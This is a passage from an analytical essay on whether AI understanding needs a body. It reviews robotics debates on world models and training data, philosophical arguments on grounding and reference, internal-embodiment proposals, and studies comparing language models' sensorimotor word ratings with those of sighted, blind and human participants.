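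LeCun's "completely useless" is an overstatement, because vision-language-action models usually begin as models of text and images, and robots that run on them fold laundry. The roboticist Martial Hebert told Fortune (2026) that some of the advances behind chatbots can also help build something like a robot's brain. LeCun's view of how robots should produce movement has more support, since newer models have mostly stopped predicting movement piece by piece as if it were text. It is still unclear whether a robot also has to predict the consequences of its actions explicitly, or whether a large enough policy learns to act as though it did. Developers could test this by training both kinds of system on the same recordings and giving them tasks that are hard to do without thinking ahead, such as clearing a crowded dinner table. AMI has raised over $1 billion, which shows that investors find explicit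 prediction plausible but not that it would help robots with such tasks.

Brooks is less enthusiastic about world models than LeCun. He considers the aim reasonable but complains in the scorecard that everyone defines the term to suit themselves. He calls it "wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars learning a world model from video games, which already contain one in their source code.

### Hurst: more data will not be enough

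Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded Agility and teaches at Oregon State University, says the premise that more training data is the answer is fundamentally flawed, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October article in MIT Technology Review. He expects it will be ten years before robots do useful work in homes.

The premise comes from language models. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that these models' training datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and quotes the view that models improve "steadily and predictably" with more data. Hurst could mean that more of the same recordings won't produce a capable robot, or that no kind of data will. The first reading fits his company's practice, since Agility trains on data from its working Digit robots. But those robots so far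 do only simple jobs such as moving bins, so they don't yet show that richer data leads to general skill.

One recent result shows how hard the premise is to check. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently without training on that task. This looked like the ability to combine skills that optimists expect from scale, but the company later found small amounts of relevant material in the training data. Hurst can argue that the robot still depended on having seen something similar, while an optimist can reply that a small amount was nearly enough. Generalist AI reports that each new task needs less additional data. That trend would count against Hurst if it also held for jobs that depend on force, such as fastening a stiff button or loosening a stuck lid.

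## Whether understanding needs a body at all, or a living one

If Brooks is right, better recordings would fix most of the problems with today's robots. Two other groups think even perfect recordings wouldn't settle whether a machine understands anything. Some philosophers and computer scientists say a system can be intelligent, or can refer to things in the world, without a body. Others, many of them neuroscientists, say a robot's body isn't enough, because the robot isn't alive and nothing is at stake for it.

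### The argument that no body is needed

Ma and Narayanan define an agent as anything that continuously senses and acts on an environment, which can be digital. They use "grounding" in roughly its usual sense and define embodiment as presence in physical space. Tan and Jaiswal use "embodiment" more loosely, as do Paolo and colleagues, so part of the disagreement among these papers is over what the word means.

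For intelligence, Ma and Narayanan take five established definitions, such as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and look for properties that would together satisfy all five. They find four, and argue that an agent without a body could have each of them:

- Motivation. The agent has to rank some states as better than others. Symbols alone contain no ranking, so it must come from outside them, but people's ratings of a chatbot's answers can supply it.
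- Prediction. This doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics.
- An understanding of cause and effect. The agent has to act and see what changes, which a program that runs code and reads the result can do.
- Learning from experience. The agent needs a way to value states and a way to find better ones. Reinforcement learning found superhuman strategies in chess and Go without a physical board.

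They conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. Their example is a language agent told to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It looks for work online, sells code fixes and small programs, and shifts its effort to whatever pays best. A human partner sets the goal and, when asked, transfers money or gets past a website's bot detection, but contributes no ideas. The partner slightly weakens the example, because she acts as the agent's body whenever it needs one. But she mostly helps it get around rules that websites and banks made for people, so the example still largely supports their conclusion.

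This argument depends mostly on its list of properties. Ma and Narayanan leave out emotion and consciousness because they consider them features of human intelligence in particular, and they say that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals. An opponent who thinks that caring about something is part of understanding it would reject the list. Still, they establish that "intelligence" has a coherent and useful sense that doesn't involve a body.

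They also answer the objection that computers are physical objects too, replying that the same computation gives the same result on different hardware. Another objection is that digital worlds carry too little information. They reply that human senses also have limits, that text can be combined with pictures and sound, and that samples can capture a continuous signal completely. The last point rests on Claude Shannon's theorem that samples taken at twice a signal's highest frequency are enough to reconstruct it. The theorem works well for phone calls. Nothing in principle prevents a complete digital record of handling an object either, but somebody first has to know what to measure and build a sensor for it, which is Brooks's complaint about touch.

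The remaining objection is that physical intuition requires a body. Ma and Narayanan say that intelligence can do without such intuition, and they point out that AI systems have learned some physical concepts, such as gravity, from images alone. But they add that this is extremely inefficient, and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way" to model physical intuition. That is a large concession, since it means they lean toward giving the machine a body where practical competence is concerned.

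### Whether a model's internal states can refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a narrower question, which is whether anything inside a language model is about dogs or rainstorms, or only about patterns in text. In a 2026 post on their paper, they give two conditions for a state to refer to something, taken from mainstream theories of how animals' brains represent the world:

1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
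2. The system has that state because carrying the information helped it, whether through evolution, learning or training.

Smoke carries information about fire but fails the second condition, since nothing selected it to do so. A frog's fly detector meets both conditions. Frogs whose detectors fired at shadows went hungry, and over many generations the frogs that reliably tracked flies survived. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, uses this example to explain the theory before attacking its use for language models.

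Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through text shaped by its writers' contact with the world. Most people's connection to quarks or ancient cities is just as indirect. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which developers train a chatbot further to be accurate. Internal states that help it give true answers persist because of what they track. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game developed an internal record of the board position, and that record affected which moves they predicted.

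On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands does not give the model any new ability to refer, because the model's own states were not selected for guiding movement. Vision-language-action models are different, and the two philosophers now call systems of this kind the most interesting cases. Training links what such a robot sees and does to whether it succeeds, so some of its states persist because they help it change the world in the intended way. The philosophers have therefore described fairly exactly how a robot could acquire the ability to refer.

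On their account, a state can refer to something even in a system with no mind, understanding or consciousness. Its content may also be partly "alien", dividing the world up in ways that help with prediction but match no human concept. The argument therefore covers only half of conceptual grounding. A model could have a state that tracks slipperiness and still not group slippery things as people do. Experimenters would need to measure whether it does.

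A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that an ordinary industrial controller should also qualify, because engineers tune its internal states to guide successful behavior. Perhaps it does, but that would be much less of a problem for a theory meant to explain only reference than for a theory of understanding.

### Borrowed meaning

The usual reply is that language models use meaning that people have already grounded. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) formalise this in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* by comparing how a person and a model get from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults and interprets texts, and also has a connection to the world through experience. The model's route has no connection to the world. It receives a prompt as tokens and outputs more tokens, which a person then interprets.

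Suppose h is someone's situation, including the question she is asking. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that people read into the model's output. The output is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when every claim in it is one that the texts support. Anything outside that set is a hallucination. A model that puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, because some odd context made those words likely, has no independent way to check. On this analysis the model has learned that people say Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that it is. Floridi and colleagues call this "epistemic parasitism", an idea they take from Harnad. Their answer to the vector grounding argument is that even if a model's internal states do track the world, they do so through the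 work of people who had connections of their own.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language models depend completely on humans for their connection to the world, and say this makes them substantially different from animals. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the facts, but disagree about whether a connection through humans is enough.

Harnad gives a clearer reason to think it doesn't. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he considers the comparison with blind people, who know a great deal about color from what others tell them. He says they can learn this way because their direct experience of other things grounds enough of their words to make sense of the rest. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define every other word in a dictionary. A person also learns about quarks from what others say, but she has enough grounded words to understand them,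 while a language model has none. This version of the objection is better because it gives a rough estimate of how much grounding a language model lacks.

It also leaves room for robots. Harnad writes that a language model that was also an autonomous robot, able to recognize and handle the things its basic words refer to, "would have a shot at it" if its abilities came close to a person's. Floridi and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a camera image or a robot's sensor reading is still a representation, so adding more of them gives the system richer content without connecting it to the world.

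This seems to be the weakest part of the paper's analysis. People made the photographs on the web, but when a robot turns a stuck lid, the lid itself causes the force reading at the robot's wrist. Human brains also receive only signals from objects, through the nerves. If the difference is that people's signals come with experience, then the robot lacks experience rather than a connection to the world. The paper emphasizes "experiential access", and allows that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently sophisticated robot could ground its symbols. The objection that a model's meaning is borrowed is therefore serious for a model trained only on text, but much weaker for a robot that learns from handling things itself. A vision-language-action model, which learns from both text and robot recordings, falls somewhere between.

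### A body with something at stake

Cojocariu, a master's student in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, objects to the same theory for a different reason. He argues that a chatbot is judged by its rater's standard of success, so getting a fact wrong loses it the rater's approval, while a frog that misjudges a fly goes hungry. He thinks grounding begins before language, in encounters that matter to the animal. A cat stalking a mouse urgently tracks its position and speed without words, and a child knows cats from stroking them and being scratched before she learns what to call them.

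The idea that understanding needs a living body belongs to an older tradition. In 1994 the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio tied reason to homeostasis, the process that keeps things like temperature and blood sugar within the limits a body can survive. Maturana and Varela defined living things as systems that keep producing their own parts, and their view of living as a process of cognition inspired the philosophers known as enactivists. More recently, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats physical limits and metabolic cost as part of what intelligence is. It also says that the importance of embodiment is more contested than that of grounding or causal reasoning.

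Ma and Narayanan reply that although every intelligent agent so far has been a living organism, this doesn't show that every possible one must be. The logic is correct, but an enactivist can still say that goals a designer sets are never the system's own. Ma and Narayanan's four properties don't address this claim about bodily meaning.

Damasio also co-wrote the most developed attempt to apply these ideas to current AI, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides embodiment into two kinds. External embodiment is interaction with the world, which roboticists work on. Internal embodiment is continuous monitoring and regulation of the system's own state, which in people depends on interoception, the sensing of hunger, temperature, fatigue and other bodily states. Kadambi and colleagues argue that language models that process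 images and video lack internal embodiment entirely, and that AI research has neglected it.

They treat interoception as different from the other senses. People can safely tolerate a wide range of light in a room, but blood sugar outside a narrow range endangers them. The brain therefore has to predict internal signals more tightly and act to control them, which gives these signals what the paper calls an "existential character". Sensors in a robot's joints are only a partial step in this direction, because they measure posture and force, much of which an outside observer could also see.

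They propose giving AI systems internal variables, such as energy, heat stress and arousal, that change over time and alter what the system finds rewarding. One test they suggest is to put an agent in a simulated world where its energy runs down and see whether it rests or looks for food even when this interrupts its task. Another is to link several agents' internal states and see whether the agents help one another.

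According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, the internal signals needn't copy biology and could track uncertainty, processing load and confidence. This makes the proposal more practical, but it no longer requires a body, let alone a living one. A program on a server can monitor its own confidence, and doing so might well reduce its mistakes. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, reports the hope that such a system would withhold an answer or look for more information when it was unsure. Ma and Narayanan could welcome this as better software.

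### The moving-dot test

Kadambi's group supports its case with a classic test of perception. When about a dozen lights mark the main joints of someone's body and everything else is dark, people immediately see a person. The group showed AI models a still picture of this kind. An early version of Google's Gemini called it a constellation, though later versions recognized a human figure. When the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed.

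One picture is more an illustration than an experiment, but the group also ran a larger test with movement. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 228 clips made from recordings of real people, 158 showing one person and 70 showing two people interacting. For each clip, the models had to choose the right description from three. They averaged 37.6% on single figures and 35.1% on pairs. Guessing would score 33.3%. People scored about 93%, though only two took the test. The models saw just eight small consecutive frames from each clip, about a quarter of a second at ordinary video speed. These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

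UCLA Health says people pass because a lifetime of bodily experience anchors their perception. Research on animals and people gives reasons to doubt this. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and found that when the chicks first saw moving dots, they preferred to approach ones that moved like an animal. This held even when the animal was a cat, whose movements the chicks had never seen or made. Human newborns show a weaker version of the effect. They prefer some dot figures to others, but *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* notes that they show no preference for a coherent walking figure over a scrambled one, so UCLA Health's statement that newborns recognize the figure as human is too strong.

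People who have never made a movement can also recognize it. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* cites studies in which people who had never had working hands understood hand actions as accurately and quickly as anyone else, though they may have developed unusually good vision to compensate. Moving one's own body may still help when the picture is poor, as *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* concludes in its title. Dot figures are very poor pictures, so bodily experience could account for part of people's advantage without being essential.

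Video-language models struggle even with a visual task that doesn't seem to require a body, let alone a living one with needs such as hunger. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested whether eight models could tell which way a camera was moving. They scored between 13.7% and 24.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing and 98% for people.

A better design for processing movement seems to help a good deal, even without a body. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, turned videos of five exercises, such as lunges and jumping jacks, into patterns of noise or dots in which a single frame shows almost nothing and only the motion reveals the action. People who had practiced only on the ordinary videos recognized 84% of the exercises in one version and 79% in the other, where guessing gives 20%. A bodiless neural network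 with a separate pathway for motion, also trained only on ordinary videos, did well above chance on both versions and better than other current video models, though not as well as people. Removing parts of the network showed that the motion pathway was critical.

The dot test shows a real gap in perception, which matters for conceptual grounding and for any robot that has to work around people. But it is poor evidence for internal embodiment, because a system could pass it without any awareness of its own hunger or fatigue. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and design to fix failures of this kind. Their main argument rests on the absence of bodily experience, which would remain after those fixes.

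### A robot that has to look after itself

A home robot could be trained with rewards for maintaining its own body as well as for finishing its chores. It would have to make its battery last the day, keep its motors from overheating and avoid tearing its soft fingertips. Researchers have already built simple software agents and soft robots that regulate internal states in a roughly similar way.

The robot's mistakes would then affect the robot itself, even if no human rater pointed them out. Lifting a cast-iron pan would drain its battery and heat its shoulder motor, so it would associate "heavy" with those effects as well as with a look and a label, and it would associate "sharp" with damage. People learn these words partly in the same way, so this could plausibly bring the robot's concepts closer to theirs. It would probably improve practical competence less, because engineers can already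 protect a motor with a temperature limit.

Internal embodiment could also make a robot less useful, since under the proposed test an agent should rest when it needs to, even if the task has to wait. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author of the internal-embodiment paper, argues that it would make AI safer, because a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation. That is plausible for a signal that tracks uncertainty. But having a reason to protect its own fingertips doesn't give a robot a reason to protect anyone else's. In the reinforcement-learning work the paper cites, agents helped one another only when the researchers had linked their internal states.

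Such a robot would still not be alive in Maturana and Varela's sense, since it doesn't produce its own parts. If its battery runs flat, it stops, and recharging restores it exactly as it was. Its owner can replace a torn fingertip, and its manufacturer can copy everything it has learned into another body. An engineer chose what counts as "good condition" for the robot and could change it, whereas no one can reprogram an animal to do without water. An enactivist could reasonably say that the robot gets its needs from people, much as a language model gets its meanings from them. One could reply that humans didn't choose their needs either, since evolution set them.

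Engineers could remove some of these differences, for instance by making damage permanent and copying impossible. The robot's behavior might not reveal whether anything then mattered to it, which is the question of bodily meaning. The effect on its concepts would be easier to test. Researchers could train two robots with identical bodies on the same chores, reward only one for maintaining itself, and ask both to rank unfamiliar objects by weight and fragility. If both rankings matched people's equally well, that would suggest that a stake in its own survival doesn't improve a robot's grasp of those properties.

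## What sensory experience adds to a model's concepts

Researchers can compare a machine's concepts with people's without building a robot. Psychologists have long asked people to rate how strongly they connect words with each sense and each part of the body, and a language model can answer the same questions. If concepts depend on sensory experience, the ratings of a model trained on text should match people's less closely for touch and movement than for, say, how pleasant a word is.

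### Rating words

For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 English words on 11 scales from 0 to 5. Six scales measure how much a person experiences something, such as a flower, by seeing, hearing, touching, tasting or smelling it, or through sensations inside the body. The other five measure how much the person experiences it through actions of the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the mouth and throat, the torso, and the rest of the head. For the Glasgow Norms, another 829 people gave seven less bodily ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a flower is and how easy it is to imagine.

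In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2023 these questions about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from text and pictures. When asked what they experienced, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

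The team compared the answers in two ways. The simpler way looks at one rating at a time, such as how strongly each word is associated with smell. It ranks all the words by people's average scores and again by the model's, then measures how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The other way is to compare how words relate to one another. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles because of how it tastes and looks. Suppose people gave pasta 4 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 4 and 4, and roses 5 and 0 (these scores are invented). The distance between two words is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so pasta is 1 away from noodles and √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 away from roses. A model does well on this measure if it places the same words close together as people do.

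The models agreed with people most on the less bodily ratings. GPT-4's ranking for pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.93, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. The researchers also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as another person did. The models passed 16 of 28 tests on the less bodily ratings (four models on seven ratings each), but only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

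GPT-4 had all six of those passes, so the paper's title describes the other three models better. On touch, sight, and the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with one another. Part of that is probably statistical, because a model that gives roughly the average answer will agree with each person better than two people with their own quirks agree with each other. Even so, a system evidently doesn't need a sense of touch to judge how much people use theirs.

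Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, better written descriptions would help a model about as much as a robot body would.

### Listing what comes to mind

When researchers ask a model to rate a word, they tell it which property to think about. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for any four properties, situations or associations that came to mind, as psychologists had previously asked people. For "art", a person might list a colorful painting, a feeling of awe, a favorite concert and creativity.

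They then used a language model to sort the answers into four categories: senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and associations between words. When two of the researchers re-sorted the answers of three models by hand, the results hardly changed. The score for each category measures whether the words that drew many answers in that category from people also drew many from the model being tested.

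The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38 across 293 words, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and pooling the answers of all 21 models gave only 0.39. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

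When the same models rated words instead, the best reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did improve. On the 93 words used in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling in rating but only 32% in listing. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two small Gemma models from Google that tracked most of the rated properties, sometimes better than the model's own ratings did. The models therefore seem to have much of the information but don't use it as people do unless asked for it.

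Some of this gap seems to come from how chatbots are trained to answer, since versions of two models that had not yet had their chatbot training were somewhat closer to people. But those versions still relied too heavily on word associations, which suggests that the gap is also partly a difference in concepts.

The result also supports the case for robots less than it first appears to. Overall, models mentioned senses and movement about as often as people did, although often for different words. The clear gap was in emotions and inner states, which a robot would not obviously gain from years of physical tasks such as loading dishwashers. The internal embodiment that Kadambi and colleagues propose is aimed more directly at that gap.

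### What pictures add

Pictures are the only sensory data that developers have added to language models on a large scale, so they are the best evidence so far on whether senses improve concepts. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings people link to vision, including how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of a rating's link to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, probably because people can both see and feel many properties, such as shape.

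But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than training on images, and OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained either. A fairer comparison is between a text model and the same model after further training on images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made four such comparisons using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. The questions were text only, so they gave the image-trained models no extra information. Training on images raised the score by 2.3 percentage points on average.

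The results for each type of question are more informative. Questions included which fruit has the roughest skin, whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and which way the bottom half of a 3 opens if the 3 is cut in half horizontally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, slightly better than the 88% scored by the graduate students who took the test. It scored 60% on visual questions, compared with the students' 85%, and wrongly answered that the half 3 opens upward rather than to the left.

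This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if models mainly lacked touch. Many people have written that pineapples are rough, but hardly anyone has written about cutting up numerals. Answering the second kind of question requires imagining a change of shape. Yang and colleagues suggest that captioned still pictures don't teach this well, and a robot that turns objects over might learn it better. However, the models date from about 2024, and newer ones may have learned to solve such puzzles without any robot data.

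Chlapanis and colleagues also found no benefit from pictures. They compared two Qwen text models with versions that could process images. The text-only model was closer to people in both pairs, by 0.02 and 0.10 in free listing, and it also did better on ratings. The models in each pair may differ in other parts of their training, and all the models were small.

According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), models trained on text and images can form human-like concepts of objects without being taught to. But only a comparison with text-only versions of these models would show whether the images were responsible. The closest comparisons so far suggest that images add little to what a model can express in words.

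Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, suggest that other senses might also add less than expected, because language may already carry a good deal of sensory information and people may draw on some senses, such as taste and smell, much less than on sight. They propose building a separate model of each sense and testing which ones improve predictions of human behavior.

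### Teaching a model the ratings

A model's poor ratings may not show that it lacks sensory experience, because training it on more text and numbers can improve them. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's 11 Lancaster ratings for 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The similarity between its map of the words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. The original model gave "shouter" fairly even scores across the ratings, while the trained one gave it high scores for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

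The improvement carried over between languages. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 in English. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's agreement with people on movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

The model hadn't touched or heard anything new, and it had seen no ratings for the test words, so it must already have known from its earlier training that shouting involves the mouth. Some of the gap that Xu and colleagues measured may therefore come from difficulty in expressing knowledge as a rating. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on ratings can substantially narrow the embodiment gap without expensive training on other senses. This holds for the gap in ratings, but a model could match every rating and still be unable to tell a slippery plate from a dry one.

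One way to test for understanding is to check whether what a system learns in one task helps with another. A person who discovers that satin is smoother than she thought can use this when she rates the word, answers a question about fabrics or picks up a satin shirt. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o-mini on 800 of the questions that Yang and colleagues had written. Its scores for individual words remained about as far from people's as before, which suggests that the model learned more about the task than about the senses. The comparison with training on ratings isn't fair, though, because the ratings supplied nearly 26,000 examples.

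### What people know without seeing

Blind people show more clearly that someone can know about an experience without having it. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers blind since birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, to rate 100 nouns on the same 0-to-5 scale. Sight ratings averaged 4.09 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones, a difference too small to be reliable. As in the tests on models, the question was how "people" experience each thing, so a blind person's high sight rating for "peacock" is a correct statement about sighted people. GPT-4's scores for touch are likewise best understood as statements about people's experience.

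Sensory experience did affect some ratings. Blind participants gave higher scores for touch than sighted participants did (3.35 against 2.74). The two groups also agreed less about which words were more visual (0.55) than about which involved more touch (0.93) or smell (0.94). Blind people thought satin was more visual than sighted people did, and perfume less visual, perhaps because they don't know what the bottles look like.

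Blind and sighted people differ more on questions about what things look like. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, had 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people sort cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. They also measured how easily sighted people put each feature into words, on a scale where 1 would mean everyone used the same word.

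| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | How readily sighted people name it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on color, although it is the easiest feature of an animal's appearance to describe. If they had learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that they mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a swan is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is white. Only the sighted participants grouped swans with other white animals, such as sheep and polar bears.

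People blind from birth can reason about how color works, even though they don't know the colors of many particular things. *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions* reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that they also understand that two bananas are probably the same color, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" without understanding what color is, but he seems to have been wrong about color in general.

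This is good evidence that language can convey much of the structure of a sense that someone lacks. It is weaker evidence about a system with no senses at all because, as Harnad pointed out, blind people can ground many of their words in other experience. Language models also need far more language than people encounter to reach their current abilities. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

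### Watching and acting

People in the blindness studies lack one sense but can move freely. In Held and Hein's carousel experiment, by contrast, a kitten could see but was carried around, so what it saw did not depend on what it did. Its vision failed to develop normally.

The kitten experiment tested how vision develops, so it provides little evidence about concepts. Kittens also have no language, and language might have made up for part of what the carried one missed. Together with the blindness studies, the experiment suggests that acting matters most for using a sense to guide the body, and less for knowing facts that other people can pass on. If so, robots' experience should improve their practical skills more than their conceptual grounding.

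Like the carried kitten, a model that learns from pictures on the web doesn't control what it sees, because people decided where to point the camera. If the kitten were a good guide to machines, such a model should be nearly helpless when it first controls a body.

### A general model at the controls

Spinelli and Martins (2026) tested this in *Embodied GPT-5.1* by connecting GPT-5.1, a general OpenAI model from 2025, to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. They say the model was trained on text and images and had no experience of a body or a simulated world, though outsiders can't check its training data. At each step, the model received a still picture along with its earlier pictures and written reasoning. It then chose how many seconds to drive forward or backward, or how many degrees to turn, and the robot's electronics ran the motors.

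The task was to find a toy penguin and touch it. In most trials, the robot started facing a wall. GPT-5.1 succeeded in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it couldn't feel because it had no sense of touch. When the task was to knock the penguin over, the model succeeded twice, failed to find the penguin twice, and once found it but didn't topple it.

Some of the robot's behavior depended on keeping track of its own movement. In one trial, it drove forward until a toy penguin on its left dropped out of view. The model reasoned that the toy must now be further to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way. In another trial, the robot ran into the penguin, backed up to see whether it had fallen, found it still standing and hit it again.

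It also made mistakes that a child probably wouldn't. It often drove forward before it was facing the penguin, so it approached in a spiral. In the trial where it correctly worked out where the missing penguin was, it later lost that penguin again, noticed a second one across the room and went after that instead. Spinelli and Martins suggest it may not have detected the distant penguin in earlier, blurrier pictures.

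They consider the results a challenge to the view that physical understanding requires a body. That seems right for simple navigation, since a passively trained model can predict roughly how the view will change when it moves, which is more than the kitten experiment would suggest. But ten trials are very few, and the experiment included no simpler controller for comparison. A short program that turned toward the place where it last saw the toy might have done as well. The robot also never had to judge weight, grip or friction, where Brooks and others think passive training fails.

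### Training the same model with and without action

Most of these studies compare models that differ in several ways at once. The most closely matched models differ only in whether they learned from pictures, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of movement or touch. The robotics company Figure has compared robots trained with and without human data, but it measured what the robots can do rather than what concepts they have. Yang and colleagues suggest, as future work, training models together with agents that act in real or simulated worlds.

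The most direct experiment would start with several copies of one model that already knows text and pictures. Each copy would then receive the same amount of further training, based on the same recordings of robots at work:

- Copy A gets the video and instructions, the robot's movements, and the readings from its joints and touch sensors.
- Copy B gets only the video and instructions.
- Copy C gets the same material as copy A, but with the movements and sensor readings shuffled so that they belong to different videos.
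- Copy D gets the video and instructions with written descriptions of what the robot felt, such as "the pan was heavier than it looked".

If A does better than B, the extra data helped. If A also does better than C, the benefit depends on pairing actions with their real consequences, not just on practice with a new kind of number. If D does as well as A, language could have carried the same information. Two more copies could repeat the carousel experiment, with one choosing a robot's actions and the other learning from the first copy's recordings.

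None of the tests should involve moving a robot, because copy A would have practiced that. Experimenters could ask each copy what comes to mind for "heavy" and "slippery", or have it rank unfamiliar objects by weight from photographs and then weigh the objects themselves. They could also ask each copy to predict what would happen in situations that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as carrying a wet jar in woolen mittens, and then try them. Weighing the objects matters because a model could learn to repeat people's mistakes about them. Questions about color would be a control, since touch and movement shouldn't help with those.

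*Symbols and grounding in large language models* sets out the logic for comparing models with and without grounding. If there is no measurable difference between them, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for the abilities in question. If they do differ, comparing them with people can show which is the better model of a human mind.

One negative result wouldn't be decisive, because robot recordings are scarce compared with text, and training on them might make a model forget some of its language. The experimenters would need to repeat the comparison with more and more robot data, mixing in text to preserve what the model already knows. If copy A's lead on questions about weight and friction kept growing, that would be the best evidence yet that acting improves concepts. If A still had no lead after a hundredfold increase in recordings, robots might become much more capable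 without their experience teaching a model anything about "heavy" that it couldn't learn by reading and watching.

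## Whether enough physical experience can be collected

The text used to train language models was already online, but robot companies have to produce most of their own data, either by steering robots or by recording people at work. Roboticists disagree about how much data is needed, and therefore about whether anyone can collect enough within decades.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In the best-known estimate, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) calculated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of video paired with motor commands and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, robots would have a ChatGPT-sized dataset in 100,000 years.

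The estimate is easy to check for text. Potter says the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. An adult reads roughly five tokens a second, so reading 20 trillion tokens without breaks would take about 127,000 years.

The 100,000-year figure is a reasonable measure of how much language models read. It is a sound target for robots' experience only if an hour of handling objects teaches a robot about as much as an hour of reading teaches a language model, and if robots have about as much to learn. Goldberg thinks robots will need more experience. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that training robots is much more complex.

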